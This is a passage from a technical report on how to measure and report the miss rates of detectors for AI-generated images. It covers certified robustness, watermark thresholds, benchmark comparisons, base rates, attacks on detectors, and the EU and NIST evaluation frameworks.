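The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the altered image. When the alteration is small, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the detector must flag similar shares of both. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers the share of flagged copies from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The proof does not depend on how the attacker found the change, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

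*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to bound a miss rate. The detector decodes a 30-bit watermark from each noisy copy, computes the share of correct bits, and takes the median over the copies as the image's score. For a change smaller than R, the score cannot fall below a known lower percentile of the copies' scores. When R equals σ, that is the 16th percentile, so an image is safe if at least 84% of its noisy copies pass the threshold. The certified FNR is the share of watermarked images that fail this condition. The worst-case FNR therefore lies between the rate that the best tested attack achieves and the certified FNR, as long as both use the same limit on the change.

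The smoothed detector also did better in ordinary tests. As JPEG quality fell from 99 to 20, its FNR stayed close to zero, while the original detector's rose to 25%.

A tester could certify a passive detector in the same way, using the median of its scores. Smoothing changes the scores, so the tester would need to recalibrate the threshold on the smoothed scores of real images. Jiang and colleagues found that a lower threshold reduced the certified FNR but raised the certified FPR, and *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a similar dependence on the threshold for a detector of manufacturing faults.

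### How small the certified changes are

The certificate measures a change by its total size, the square root of the summed squares, as Carlini and Farid did, whereas most attack tests limit the change to each value. Jiang and colleagues used images of 128 by 128 pixels, which have 49,152 colour values, so even a small limit on each value allows a large total change that the certificate may not cover.

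| Change to a 128 × 128 image | Total size |
|---|---|
| Largest change that 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.1 can certify | 0.32 |
| One brightness step (of 255) on every value | 0.87 |
| 0.01 on every value | 2.2 |
| Eight steps on every value, as in Mavali and colleagues' attacks | 7.0 |

The first row follows from sampling error. Even if the detector flags all 10,000 copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Changing the whole image by one brightness step, which no viewer would notice, exceeds this radius. This explains how Guo and colleagues drove the FNR of a smoothed watermark detector to 100% with changes of at most 0.01 per value, even though the detector came with a guarantee.

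More noise would extend the certificate, but certifying a total change of 7.0 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than twice the range from black to white. Far less noise already hides the features the detector relies on. Jiang and colleagues found the best certified results at intermediate noise, and Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, identify the same obstacle for large images in general. They group pixels together so that the image stays recognisable under noise. Grouping would probably work badly for a passive detector because it removes the fine detail where many traces of generation lie.

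Attackers also crop, rotate or shift an image by a few pixels, which alters nearly every pixel value, so the total change is large even though the picture looks the same. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to image matching, states its guarantee only for changes added to the image within the certified radius. Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images with 100,000 noisy copies each took more than 1,500 GPU hours.

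A certified FNR of 100% at some size means only that the method cannot rule out a successful attack of that size, not that one exists. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that a wide gap remains between certified and tested robustness. A certificate gives a useful bound on misses for the smallest changes, but for larger ones the tester still has to run attacks.

### Watermark thresholds from chance matches

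Watermark detectors offer another kind of guarantee, which concerns false alarms. Suppose that the watermark is a string of 32 bits, chosen at random. A decoder run on an unmarked photograph still outputs some string, and each of its bits matches the watermark with probability one half. The chance that more than 26 bits match is

[C(32, 27) + C(32, 28) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³² = 242,825 / 4,294,967,296,

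or 0.0057%. The operator can therefore choose a threshold without collecting any real images.

Requiring at least 26 matches instead of more than 26 raises the probability to 0.027%. Jiang and colleagues require at least 25 of 30 bits to match and state an FPR below 0.01%, but the same sum gives 0.016%.

This probability is an average over all the watermarks the operator could have drawn, whereas a measured FPR applies only to the watermark in use. The two can differ widely. If a decoder outputs nearly the same string for most photographs, almost every choice of watermark gives an FPR of zero, and a few give a very high one. A tester should therefore also run the detector on real photographs with the actual watermark. By the rule of three, the tester would need more than 50,000 photographs without a false alarm to confirm a rate of 0.0057%.

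*RAW* (2024), by contrast, calibrates its watermark detector on sample images. As the paper acknowledges, the resulting guarantee fails if someone manipulates the test images, because they no longer resemble the sample.

A strict threshold causes misses once an attack or ordinary processing damages the watermark. The table is based on the assumption that each watermark bit in a marked image survives independently with the same probability.

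| Matches required (of 32) | Chance match | FNR if 95% of bits survive | FNR if 90% survive | FNR if 80% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 23 | 1.0% | <0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| At least 26 | 0.027% | 0.1% | 4% | 46% |
| More than 26 | 0.0057% | 0.5% | 9% | 64% |

The operating point thus matters as much for watermark detectors as for passive ones. An operator who could accept an FPR of 1% would miss 9% of the most heavily damaged images instead of 64%.

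### ImageDetectBench

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of detector is ImageDetectBench, the benchmark from Guo and colleagues' 2024 paper. The paper also appears in *Synthetic & Adversarial ForEnsics* (CVF, 2026), the proceedings of a CVPR workshop. The benchmark pairs four collections of photographs with four generators: MS COCO with Stable Diffusion 2.1, Google CC with DALL-E 3, Flickr30k with DeepFloyd IF, and TextCaps with Hunyuan-DiT. The photographs' captions served as prompts. Each pair has 20,000 training images and 2,000 test images, half of them real.

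Guo and colleagues trained UnivCLIP, FreqDetect and DE-FAKE separately on each pair. The four watermark detectors were Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the starting noise; Stable Signature, which alters the generator; and plain and smoothed versions of StegaStamp, which alters the finished image. Tree-Ring and Stable Signature work only with Stable Diffusion, so their FNRs come from one pair.

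On unaltered images, the watermark detectors missed at most 1% of marked images, and their reported false positive rate was zero to two decimal places in every pair. The passive detectors made more errors of both kinds.

| Passive detector | FNR over the four pairs | FPR over the four pairs | Estimated FNR at 1% FPR | Estimated FNR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE-FAKE | 1–5% | 1–6% | 19% | 70% |
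| UnivCLIP | 1–5% | 1–9% | 21% | 73% |
| FreqDetect | 8–26% | 6–30% | 74% | 98% |

The comparison is flawed because the two groups of detectors ran at very different FPRs. Guo and colleagues set the watermark thresholds to keep the chance of a false match below 0.01%, but left the passive detectors at their usual thresholds, with FPRs of 1% to 30%. An FNR of 5% at an FPR of 7% is therefore not directly comparable to an FNR of 0% at an FPR near zero.

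The last two columns give a rough correction for the Stable Diffusion pair. The correction assumes normal score distributions with equal spread, fitted to the published FNR and FPR, so it could be well off, especially at 0.01%. The corrected figures suggest that a passive detector as strict as the watermark detectors would miss most synthetic images. The flaw therefore favours the passive detectors, and correcting it would strengthen the paper's conclusion that watermarks work better on marked images. A proper test would set every threshold on the same real images, at several FPRs.

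The training setup also favours the passive detectors, since each was trained on 10,000 images from the generator it was tested on, while StegaStamp's decoder was not trained on images from any of the four generators. When Guo and colleagues tested the passive detectors on the other pairs, average accuracy was 29% lower. UnivCLIP, trained on the DeepFloyd IF pair, reached only 58% on the DALL-E 3 pair.

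The results under attack are less certain. Both versions of StegaStamp held up well against attackers who could only query the detector, but Saberi and colleagues attacked the same method with a transfer attack, which needs no queries. They trained a stand-in classifier on marked and unmarked images and altered images to fool it. StegaStamp's AUROC fell to about 0.5 at a limit of 12 brightness steps, a change that may be visible, and Tree-Ring's fell to 0.14 at only two steps. They altered unmarked images as well as marked ones, which exaggerates the drop, and they report no FNR at a fixed threshold. Even so, resistance to query attacks appears to be weak evidence of resistance to transfer attacks.

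### Synthetic images without a mark

As the first section pointed out, these watermark FNRs cover only marked images. If a share m of all synthetic images carries the mark, the overall miss rate is

FNR = 1 − m × (1 − FNR on marked images).

With an FNR of 1% on marked images and m = 60%, the watermark detector misses 41% of all synthetic images. By the estimate above, UnivCLIP would miss 21% at an FPR of 1%, so the watermark detector would miss fewer only if more than about 80% of synthetic images carried its mark.

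An operator can run both detectors and flag an image if either one does. If UnivCLIP misses marked and unmarked images equally often, and the two detectors' misses are independent, the combination misses about 8.5% of all synthetic images in this example, and the FPR barely rises above 1%. But the 8.5% figure assumes people choose generators without regard to detection. Someone who wants to avoid detection can pick a generator that adds no mark, and then the FNR is that of the passive detector alone.

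## From test results to error rates in use

The proportion of a detector's flags that are right and the proportion of the images it passes that are synthetic both depend on the base rate (the share of incoming images that are synthetic), as well as on the detector's FNR and FPR. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 1%, or 10,000, are synthetic. The table applies the operating points from the normal-curve example, before any attack, to these uploads.

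| FPR | FNR | Synthetic images caught | Real images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 9,100 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1% | 25% | 7,500 | 9,900 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 4,600 | 990 | 82% |

At an FPR of 1%, more than half the flags fall on real images, because the platform receives 99 real images for every synthetic one. The strictest threshold makes most flags right but lets 5,400 synthetic images through instead of 2,500. With p as the base rate,

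share of correct flags = p × (1 − FNR) / [p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR].

A flag multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by (1 − FNR)/FPR, which is 75 at an FPR of 1% and 460 at 0.1%. If 1% of images are synthetic, a flag at the 1% FPR raises the odds from 1:99 to 75:99.

### How much the base rate matters

The same detector can be nearly useless in one place and reliable in another.

| Base rate | Correct flags at 1% FPR | Correct flags at 0.1% FPR | Synthetic share of passed images at 1% FPR |
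|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 32% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 43% | 82% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 96% | 99% | 8% |

The last row is roughly a fact-checker's situation. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the UK charity checks. Its staff choose doubtful material to check, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary uploads. At that base rate, almost every flag is correct, but one in twelve or thirteen passed images is still synthetic, so a pass is weak evidence that a picture is real.

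Layton, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found no study that measured the base rate of deepfakes on the internet. They compared popular deepfake datasets of video, images and speech with datasets for detecting network intrusions. Attacks are usually the minority in the intrusion datasets, but the deepfake datasets tend to contain more fakes than real media, and the speech datasets suggest a base rate of 88%. The share of a detector's flags that are correct will be far higher on such a dataset than it would be in use.

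The paper's main example is a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month, of which about four use fake speech. The detector with the best equal error rate, 4.1%, catches all four but also flags 1,182 real calls, so only about one flag in 300 is correct. A simpler detector, with an equal error rate of 25.5%, catches two of the four. At its FPR of 8.8%, it would wrongly flag about 390 calls (the paper prints 38, which does not fit that rate), and 0.47% of its flags would be correct. Neither detector is much help, but the one that is six times worse on the usual metric raises a third as many false alarms.

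Layton and colleagues also compare two thresholds for one image detector. At an FPR of 0.1% it misses 10% of fakes, and at 0.01% it misses 17%. If half the images are fake, nearly all flags are right at either threshold, and the looser one is better because it catches 450 of every 500 fakes instead of 415. But at a base rate of 0.01%, only 8% of flags would be right at the looser threshold, against 45% at the stricter one. They recommend reporting results for a wide range of base rates, from 90% down to 0.01%. If there is an estimate of the base rate, they suggest also including rates ten times higher and ten times lower than it.

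### When only some images are attacked

A test gives one FNR for unaltered images and another for attacked ones, while an operator receives both kinds. If a share a of the synthetic images has been through an attack,

overall FNR = (1 − a) × clean FNR + a × FNR under attack.

If the platform compresses or resizes every upload, the FNR on images processed the same way should replace the clean FNR. The table uses the normal-curve example at an FPR of 1% and a base rate of 1%.

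| Share attacked | Overall FNR | Synthetic images caught, of 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 7,500 | 43% |
| 10% | 29% | 7,120 | 42% |
| 50% | 44% | 5,600 | 36% |
| 100% | 63% | 3,700 | 27% |

Nobody knows what share of synthetic images are attacked on a live platform, and the detector's output doesn't show it, because the operator doesn't know which synthetic images the detector missed. When half the synthetic images are attacked, attacked images make up only a third of the synthetic images caught. If total flags fall from 1.74% of uploads to about 1.37%, attackers may have started altering every synthetic image, or people may be posting half as many synthetic images. Auditing the images that pass is slow, because 10,000 of them would contain only about 25 synthetic ones if there were no attacks, and an auditor working by eye would miss many of those.

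The share also changes in response to the detector. People have little reason to alter their images if a platform only adds a small label, but they have a strong reason if it deletes posts or blocks payments. An estimate made before the detector goes live, or while it has no consequences, will therefore probably be too low afterwards.

It is better to vary the assumed share of synthetic images that attackers alter and see whether the choice of detector changes. Suppose detector A misses 25% of unaltered synthetic images and 63% of attacked ones, while detector B misses 35% and 45%. A misses fewer overall if attackers alter less than about 36% of synthetic images, and B misses fewer above that. An operator who cannot estimate the share may still have a view on whether it is above or below 36%.

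Counting images equally can also understate the harm from missed images. If attacked images are a tenth of the total but cause 80% of the harm, a detector with an overall FNR of 29% can miss images responsible for 55% of the harm.

### Tests on images in circulation

Images people have actually posted avoid some of this guesswork because they already include whatever processing and evasion their makers applied. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from material that users sent in 2024 to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used at first mainly by journalists and fact-checkers, and from X posts that readers had marked as possibly manipulated. The image part has 1,208 fakes and 767 real pictures, all with photorealistic faces. An image counts as fake if AI produced any part of it, so the fakes include partly edited photographs.

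The team tested three open detectors as released, and eight commercial models in December 2024. It ran the best three commercial models on the whole set and withheld their names. The table converts recall to FNR. The commercial FPRs are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.1% | 99% |
| DistilDIRE | 13% | 83% |
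| NPR | 71% | 22% |
| Commercial model 1 | 21% | about 4% |
| Commercial model 2 | 29% | about 1% |
| Commercial model 3 | 36% | about 2% |

UnivFD has the lowest miss rate because it flags nearly everything. Its AUROC is 0.56, and the other two open detectors score 0.52 and 0.53. The commercial models are much better. On this test set, where 61% of the images are fake, 99% of the second commercial model's flags are right. If 1% of the images were fake, roughly 40% of its flags would be right at the same error rates, though the figure could be anywhere from 30% to 56% because the published precision is rounded.

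That calculation may be too pessimistic for ordinary uploads, because the real pictures in this set are ones that somebody found suspicious, and they may be harder for a detector to classify than everyday photographs. The miss rates, however, may be too low. The labellers excluded images they could not classify, and when they found no trustworthy source, they called an image fake if it showed at least three signs of AI, such as waxy skin or merged fingers. The most convincing fakes are therefore the most likely to have been excluded. When the team leader rechecked 269 images, 9% of the labels changed, always between "unknown" and a definite answer.

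Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, used 232 images from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a collection of political fakes and disputed pictures that circulated on social media, mostly on X. They report the FNR as a false acceptance rate, the share of fakes that a tool passes as real. To find out what an ordinary user would experience, they used each tool's own verdict where it gave one and a threshold of 0.5 otherwise.

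The paper's text gives 214 fakes and 18 real images, but its published results fit 200 and 32. We can use the second pair of counts, with each commercial tool's accuracy and FNR, to calculate how many real images it flagged as fake.

| Tool | FNR | Real images flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 5.5% | 4 of 32 | 0.96 |
| Is It AI | 12% | 0 of 31 | 0.96 |
| AI or Not | 12% | 1 of 32 | 0.95 |
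| Hive | 18.5% | 1 of 32 | 0.94 |
| Winston | 43.5% | 2 of 32 | 0.86 |
| Deepfake Detector | 58.5% | 0 of 32 | 0.69 |

Some of these misses may not be errors for a synthetic-image detector, because the "fake" label also covers memes, cartoons and pictures edited in ordinary software. A detector that classifies a hand-edited photograph as not synthetic is correct. The figures therefore measure how well the tools catch misleading political pictures, and their FNR on wholly synthetic images could be lower.

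The set has too few real images to estimate false positive rates precisely. AI or Not flagged one of 32 real images, which is consistent with a true FPR anywhere between 0.6% and 16%. At a base rate of 1%, the share of its flags that are correct could be anywhere from about 5% to about 60%. Because most of the images are fake, a detector can also get high accuracy by flagging nearly everything. F3Net had the highest accuracy of the academic detectors, 89% on the 188 images where the software found a face. That accuracy and its FNR of 2.9% together imply that it flagged all 15 real images as fake.

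*CivicBench* (2026), a test of video detectors on political footage, gives a better idea of how high the FPR can be. At their developers' thresholds, the published detectors flagged 10.6% to 37.0% of real clips. Finding out whether image detectors do as badly on political photographs would require testing them on thousands of real ones.

### Spot checks of company tools

Journalists have published much smaller checks of the watermark detectors that AI companies offer to the public. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, report a Reuters test of 40 pictures from Meta's generator, Muse Image. Meta's preview tool verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

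Forty images are enough to show that cropping is a serious weakness. The 95% interval for the miss rate on cropped images runs from 40% to 69%, although Meta's website had stated that the tool could identify its images even when cropped. Meta replied that heavy cropping may remove the signal and that the tool was a preview. The test doesn't measure how often the tool misses Muse images in circulation, which depends on how many people crop them and how tightly. If one upload in ten were cropped this much and the tool missed none of the rest, the FNR on Muse images would be about 5.5%. But the tool may miss some intact images too, since by the rule of three its perfect score on the originals is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7.5%.

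The opposite error appeared in October. Google had just launched a public site for identifying content made with its own or its partners' AI tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

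Five cases prove at most that such flags occur. Calculating an FPR requires a set of real images chosen without regard to the tool's verdict, which investigators looking for errors rarely have. The labels are also uncertain, since a politician may not know what an assistant did to a photograph. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* describes how, during the 2026 UK elections, social media users suspected AI in a picture of a real event that the Scottish National Party had edited to lighten a billboard. If an AI tool made an edit like that, a verdict of "made or edited" would be correct but would still mislead most readers.

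Reports from earlier in the year suggest that the interface through which people use a detector can add errors. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, three times about one AI-doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini answered first that the photograph carried Google's watermark, then that it was authentic, and then that Google's AI had not made it. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes similar contradictions over a single video file. A watermark's calculated chance of a false match does not include mistakes by a chatbot that relays the result. Testers should submit images through the same interface as users, several times each if the answers vary.

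### What each error costs

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each error is. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the expected cost per image is

p × FNR × M + (1 − p) × FPR × F.

On the platform with 1% synthetic uploads, loosening the threshold from an FPR of 0.1% to 1% catches 2,900 more synthetic images and flags 8,910 more real ones. That is worth doing if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Loosening it further to 5% catches another 1,600 synthetic images and flags another 39,600 real ones, so a miss would have to be about 25 times as bad. At a base rate of 25%, a miss would have to be only about 0.1 times as bad as a false alarm for the first step and 0.75 times as bad for the second, so a newsroom that considers the errors equally bad should accept an FPR of 5%.

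In content moderation, the harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the platform does with the flagged image. Labeling a real photo as synthetic annoys the photographer, but deleting it can remove evidence of a real event. A platform might reasonably use a loose threshold for sending images to reviewers and a much stricter one for deleting them automatically.

For a newsroom, publishing a fake is usually worse than spending another hour checking a real picture, and staff have evidence besides the detector's result. Ofonagoro, in *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, describes a case where a watermark helped to expose a fake of a US senator, and recommends combining detection with source checks and reverse-image searches. The danger is that staff will assume an unflagged image is real, particularly when the detector looks for watermarks from only some generators.

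In fraud checks, the base rate is low and attackers are determined. A false alarm may lead only to an extra phone call, but these calls add up quickly, as the call centre example shows. The relevant FNR is the one under attack, since a fraudster has money at stake and may get repeated attempts. The base rate is hard to estimate even from official figures. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) points out that voice-clone fraud can go unidentified within general statistics on business email scams.

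### Human review of flags

Many operators send flagged images to people before acting on them. At an FPR of 1%, the platform in the first table would produce 17,400 flags per million uploads. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 580 hours. Layton and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which reviewers who see mostly false alarms stop paying attention. Experiments on human judges may miss this effect. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), for example, used equal numbers of real and fake videos and acknowledges that this does not reflect real prevalence.

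Reviewers can only remove flags, so they reduce false alarms at the price of more misses. If they wrongly clear a share r of the synthetic images they see,

FNR after review = FNR + (1 − FNR) × r.

Suppose the reviewers judge by eye and get 62% of both synthetic and real images right, the overall rate in Microsoft's online quiz. They would clear 2,850 of the 7,500 synthetic images, raising the FNR from 25% to 53.5%. They would also uphold about 3,760 of the 9,900 wrong flags, so the share of correct flags would rise only from 43% to 55%. Reviewers need information that the detector lacks, such as the original source or another photograph of the same event. Chandra and colleagues' labellers used such information, and an operator who copies them should allow far more than two minutes per image.

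### Decay as generators change

A miss rate can also go out of date without any attack, if generators that the detector handles badly come to produce a larger share of synthetic images. Lin and colleagues' results suggest how high the miss rate can rise. Three detectors from a US government research programme missed between 82% and 99% of the fake political images. At least two of them were built for images from an older type of generator, and Lin and colleagues suspect that nobody has updated any of the three since the programme ended. The detectors were also trained on narrow data, so age may not be the only cause. Test sets go out of date too. Chandra and colleagues restrict access to theirs until May 2027, by which time they expect generators to have advanced far beyond it.

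Commercial tools get better or worse as vendors update them, and vendors may not tell users about the updates. Hive's miss rate on unaltered images has ranged from zero to 40% across tests, but the images differed too much to tell how much of that variation comes from changes to the product. Lin and colleagues ran all their commercial tests in September 2025 to limit the effect of updates.

An operator can track the decay by regularly running known synthetic images through the live system, including some from the newest generators and some altered by an attack. With 400 such images a month, a miss rate near 25% has a margin of error of about four points, so a rise to 35% should show up within a month or two. Running recent photographs from known cameras through the same system shows whether the FPR has also changed.

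## What a report of a miss rate should contain

This example uses an invented detector, Lantern, and invented results. The tester used 25,000 photographs to set two thresholds, for FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, then kept them fixed. The synthetic test set had 2,000 images, 200 from each of ten generators, with a new prompt for every image. The tester checked the FPR on another 25,000 photographs. The brackets give 95% Wilson intervals, in percent.

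| Synthetic images | FNR, 1% threshold | FNR, 0.1% threshold | FNR for worst generator, 1% threshold | Measured FPR, 1% threshold | Measured FPR, 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12% (11–13) | 34% (32–36) | 41% (34–48) | 1.1% (1.0–1.2) | 0.12% (0.08–0.17) |
| Ordinary processing | 28% (26–30) | 57% (55–59) | 58% (51–65) | 1.9% (1.7–2.1) | 0.24% (0.19–0.31) |
| Transfer attack | 63% (61–65) | 86% (84–87) | 88% (83–92) | as unaltered | as unaltered |
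| Adaptive attack | 91% (90–92) | 98% (97–99) | 100% (98–100) | as unaltered | as unaltered |

A company selling Lantern could truthfully advertise that the detector catches 88% of synthetic images at an FPR of about 1%. A buyer who expects deliberate evasion needs the bottom row, where Lantern catches 9%. The intervals apply to these ten generators, not to future ones.

The FPR columns matter most in the second row, where processing raised the scores of photographs, so the FNR of 28% comes with nearly twice the intended FPR. If the tester raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of processed photographs, the FNR would be about 37%, assuming normal score distributions. A platform that compresses every upload should plan for 37%. The attack rows have the same FPRs as the first row because the attacker doesn't alter photographs.

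Nine statements should accompany the figures.

| Statement | For Lantern | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threshold | Finite-sample rule on 25,000 photographs, before any attack | That an operator could have set a threshold which the tester really tuned on the test images |
| Real-image sources | Five collections, 5,000 photographs from each in both sets | That the FPR holds for any photograph |
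| Generators and dates | Ten named versions, released January 2025 to August 2026 | That a result on old generators holds for current ones |
| Preprocessing | 512-pixel crop and JPEG quality 95 for every file; ordinary processing adds shrinking to 75% and JPEG quality 70 | That a detector which recognises file formats has found traces of generation |
| Threat model | Transfer: six public detectors, no queries. Adaptive: full access to Lantern, with a miss if any of 20 random starts succeeds | That a weak attack shows the worst case |
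| Image-quality limit | At most 8 brightness steps of 255 on any colour value | That every missed image would still convince a viewer |
| ASR definition | Share of initially caught images that escape: 58% for the transfer attack, 90% for the adaptive one, at the 1% threshold | That the ASR is the FNR, or a fall in AUROC |
| Abstentions | No inconclusive verdicts; unreadable files count as passed | That the rate covers images the detector declined to judge |
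| Detector version | Lantern 2.3, tested in November 2026 | That the result survives the next update |

Small preprocessing choices can change a comparison between detectors. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images that had circulated as evidence for claims about public events. Cropping a social media post down to the picture raised recall for most visual detectors but lowered it for most general-purpose multimodal models. A report should therefore state its cropping rule, because the choice could favour either kind of detector.

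The tester should also publish a file with one row per image, giving its generator, its prompt number and its score under each condition. Readers can then calculate figures that the table leaves out, such as the share of images that go undetected under at least one attack, or the FNR at an FPR of 0.5%.

### The EU Code of Practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that machines can detect it. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, completed in June 2026, describes how companies can show that they comply. Signatories normally apply digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, and offer a detector for the marks. Passive detection is optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the legal requirements.

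For reliability, signatories must measure how accurately their detector finds the marks in unaltered content, and how that accuracy varies with the size and subject of the content. They must demonstrate "low error rates" on their own marked output and on other content. The Code sets no numeric limit on these error rates and doesn't specify a false positive rate at which to measure misses.

The glossary loosens this further by defining the error rate as the probability that a detector will misclassify content as "AI-generated or manipulated". Read literally, that covers only false alarms. The requirement to test marked output suggests that the drafters meant to include misses, but a signatory that reported only a false alarm rate could cite the definition to justify the omission.

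The Code requires signatories to assess how well their marks and detectors resist deliberate copying, removal, regeneration and modification attacks, as well as ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Signatories choose which attacks are plausible, and the Code sets no pass threshold. It requires only that they maintain "intended performance levels" as far as is technically feasible. The Code's measure of resistance to malicious behaviour is whether the detector can verify that a mark is intact. This suits forgery better than removal, because a successful removal leaves no mark to verify, so signatories should also report the FNR after removal attacks.

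Signatories may meet the requirements with their marks combined rather than with each mark alone. This is reasonable for a company that uses two marks, but it can hide a weak watermark. Suppose 70% of the test files keep their metadata, and the watermark detector misses 40% of images. Together the two marks miss 12%, because the metadata identifies most of the images that the watermark detector misses. On a social network that strips metadata from every upload, the miss rate is 40%. The report should therefore include a row for images without metadata.

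Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against internal benchmarks and may choose whether to involve outside experts. They must provide compliance documents to market surveillance authorities that make a reasoned request, but the testing commitment does not require them to publish the results. Two signatories could both report low error rates to the authorities after testing with different images, attacks and thresholds.

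### The Commission's technical studies

To support work on the Code, the Commission procured three studies, released in May 2026 as *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026). The image and video study, Fritz's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026), is more specific than the Code. It recommends measuring TPR and FPR again after each kind of processing, including JPEG compression at qualities 75 and 50, blur, resizing, and a crop that keeps the central 80%. It also calls for a precise threat model, tests with full knowledge of the watermark method, and a separate false positive rate for forged marks.

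Averaging the loss of accuracy across kinds of processing into one robustness score, as Fritz suggests, would hide the largest loss. If cropping lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points and four other changes lower it by one point each, the average loss is under 10 points, even though anyone can crop an image.

His limits for image quality could be useful to testers of attacks, though he proposes them for the damage done by the watermark itself. One is a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 30 decibels. For an average change of d brightness steps, measured as a root mean square,

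PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255/d).

Changing every value by 8 steps gives a PSNR of 30.07 decibels, so an attack at the common limit of 8 steps always passes Fritz's PSNR limit. Fritz's other two limits are an SSIM of about 0.95 or more and a Fréchet inception distance (FID) within 5 to 10 points of the value for unmarked images. FID compares whole collections of images, so it cannot show whether one attacked picture is acceptable. RAID's images at 8 steps had an average SSIM of 0.85, so a tester who applied the PSNR limit alone would accept images that the SSIM limit would reject.

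Companies and regulators also need to agree on what "effective" and "reliable" mean. The text study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), defines a technique as effective if it can tell AI-generated text from human writing, and reliable if it works consistently and is hard to forge. In the Code, telling the two apart comes under reliability, and a solution is effective if people can access and understand its results. A claim that a detector is "effective" under the Code's definition therefore gives no information about its miss rate.

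Puccetti also finds that text marks which survive heavy editing are easier to abuse, because someone can change the text, keep the mark, and so attribute false words to the provider. Marks that resist forgery tend to be easy to remove. A report on marks should therefore give the forgery rate next to the FNR, so that readers can see whether a developer has improved one at the expense of the other.

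### NIST's evaluation and the TRIED checklist

NIST, the US standards institute, runs a series of tests in which some teams submit generators and others submit detectors. Its *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025) lists AUROC, the equal error rate, TPR at an FPR of 10%, and two Brier scores, which measure how far a detector's scores are from the correct answers. The Brier score for synthetic images is the average of (p − 1)², where p is the detector's score for each image, and the Brier score for real images is the average of p².

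Separate Brier scores show which kind of image a detector handles badly, but they do not determine the FNR. A detector that scores every synthetic image 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 on those images, as does one that scores a quarter of them 0 and the rest 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the first misses none and the second misses 25%.

An FPR of 10% is also far too high for most uses. In the normal-curve example, the attack raises the FNR from 4% to 24% at that FPR, and from 25% to 63% at an FPR of 1%. NIST asks each team to declare its threshold in the name of its results file, but none of the listed metrics uses it. NIST could easily add the FNR and FPR at the declared threshold, which would test the threshold that each team chose in advance.

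The plan has no separate test on processed or attacked images, although the generator teams try to make images that pass as human-made. NIST has scheduled a challenge on embedding and detecting image watermarks for October 2026. Its evaluation plan, which NIST's website lists as still to come, will show whether the challenge includes removal attacks.

WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that helps journalists check suspected deepfakes, publishes TRIED, a checklist for detection tools. It covers, among other things, whether developers trained the tool on compressed social media files, whether people can afford it and use it offline, and whether it shows when it was last updated. In a comment on NIST's standards work, WITNESS (2025) argued that detection metrics put too much weight on technical performance and overlook such questions. The criticism has some force, since WITNESS's *New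 Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases its experts analysed yielded no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality. An FNR that leaves out those cases covers only the easier ones.

The TRIED checklist is no substitute for error rates. It has 59 items worth up to three points each, and a total above 143 earns the label "truly effective". One item covers testing against adversarial attacks, and a developer satisfies it by running the test, whatever the result. A tool that missed 91% of attacked images would get the same three points as one that missed 5%. A developer can also get two points for an item by answering "to do" with a justification. Doing this for every item gives 118 points, enough for the label "moderately effective" before completing any of the work.

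TRIED also favours degrees over verdicts of "real" or "fake". This may help a journalist, but a tester has to state which degrees count as a detection before measuring the FNR, as with inconclusive verdicts. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the biometric standard, comes closer than any of these schemes to what the Lantern table needs, because it requires a separate error rate for each type of attack.

### Publishing attacked images and thresholds

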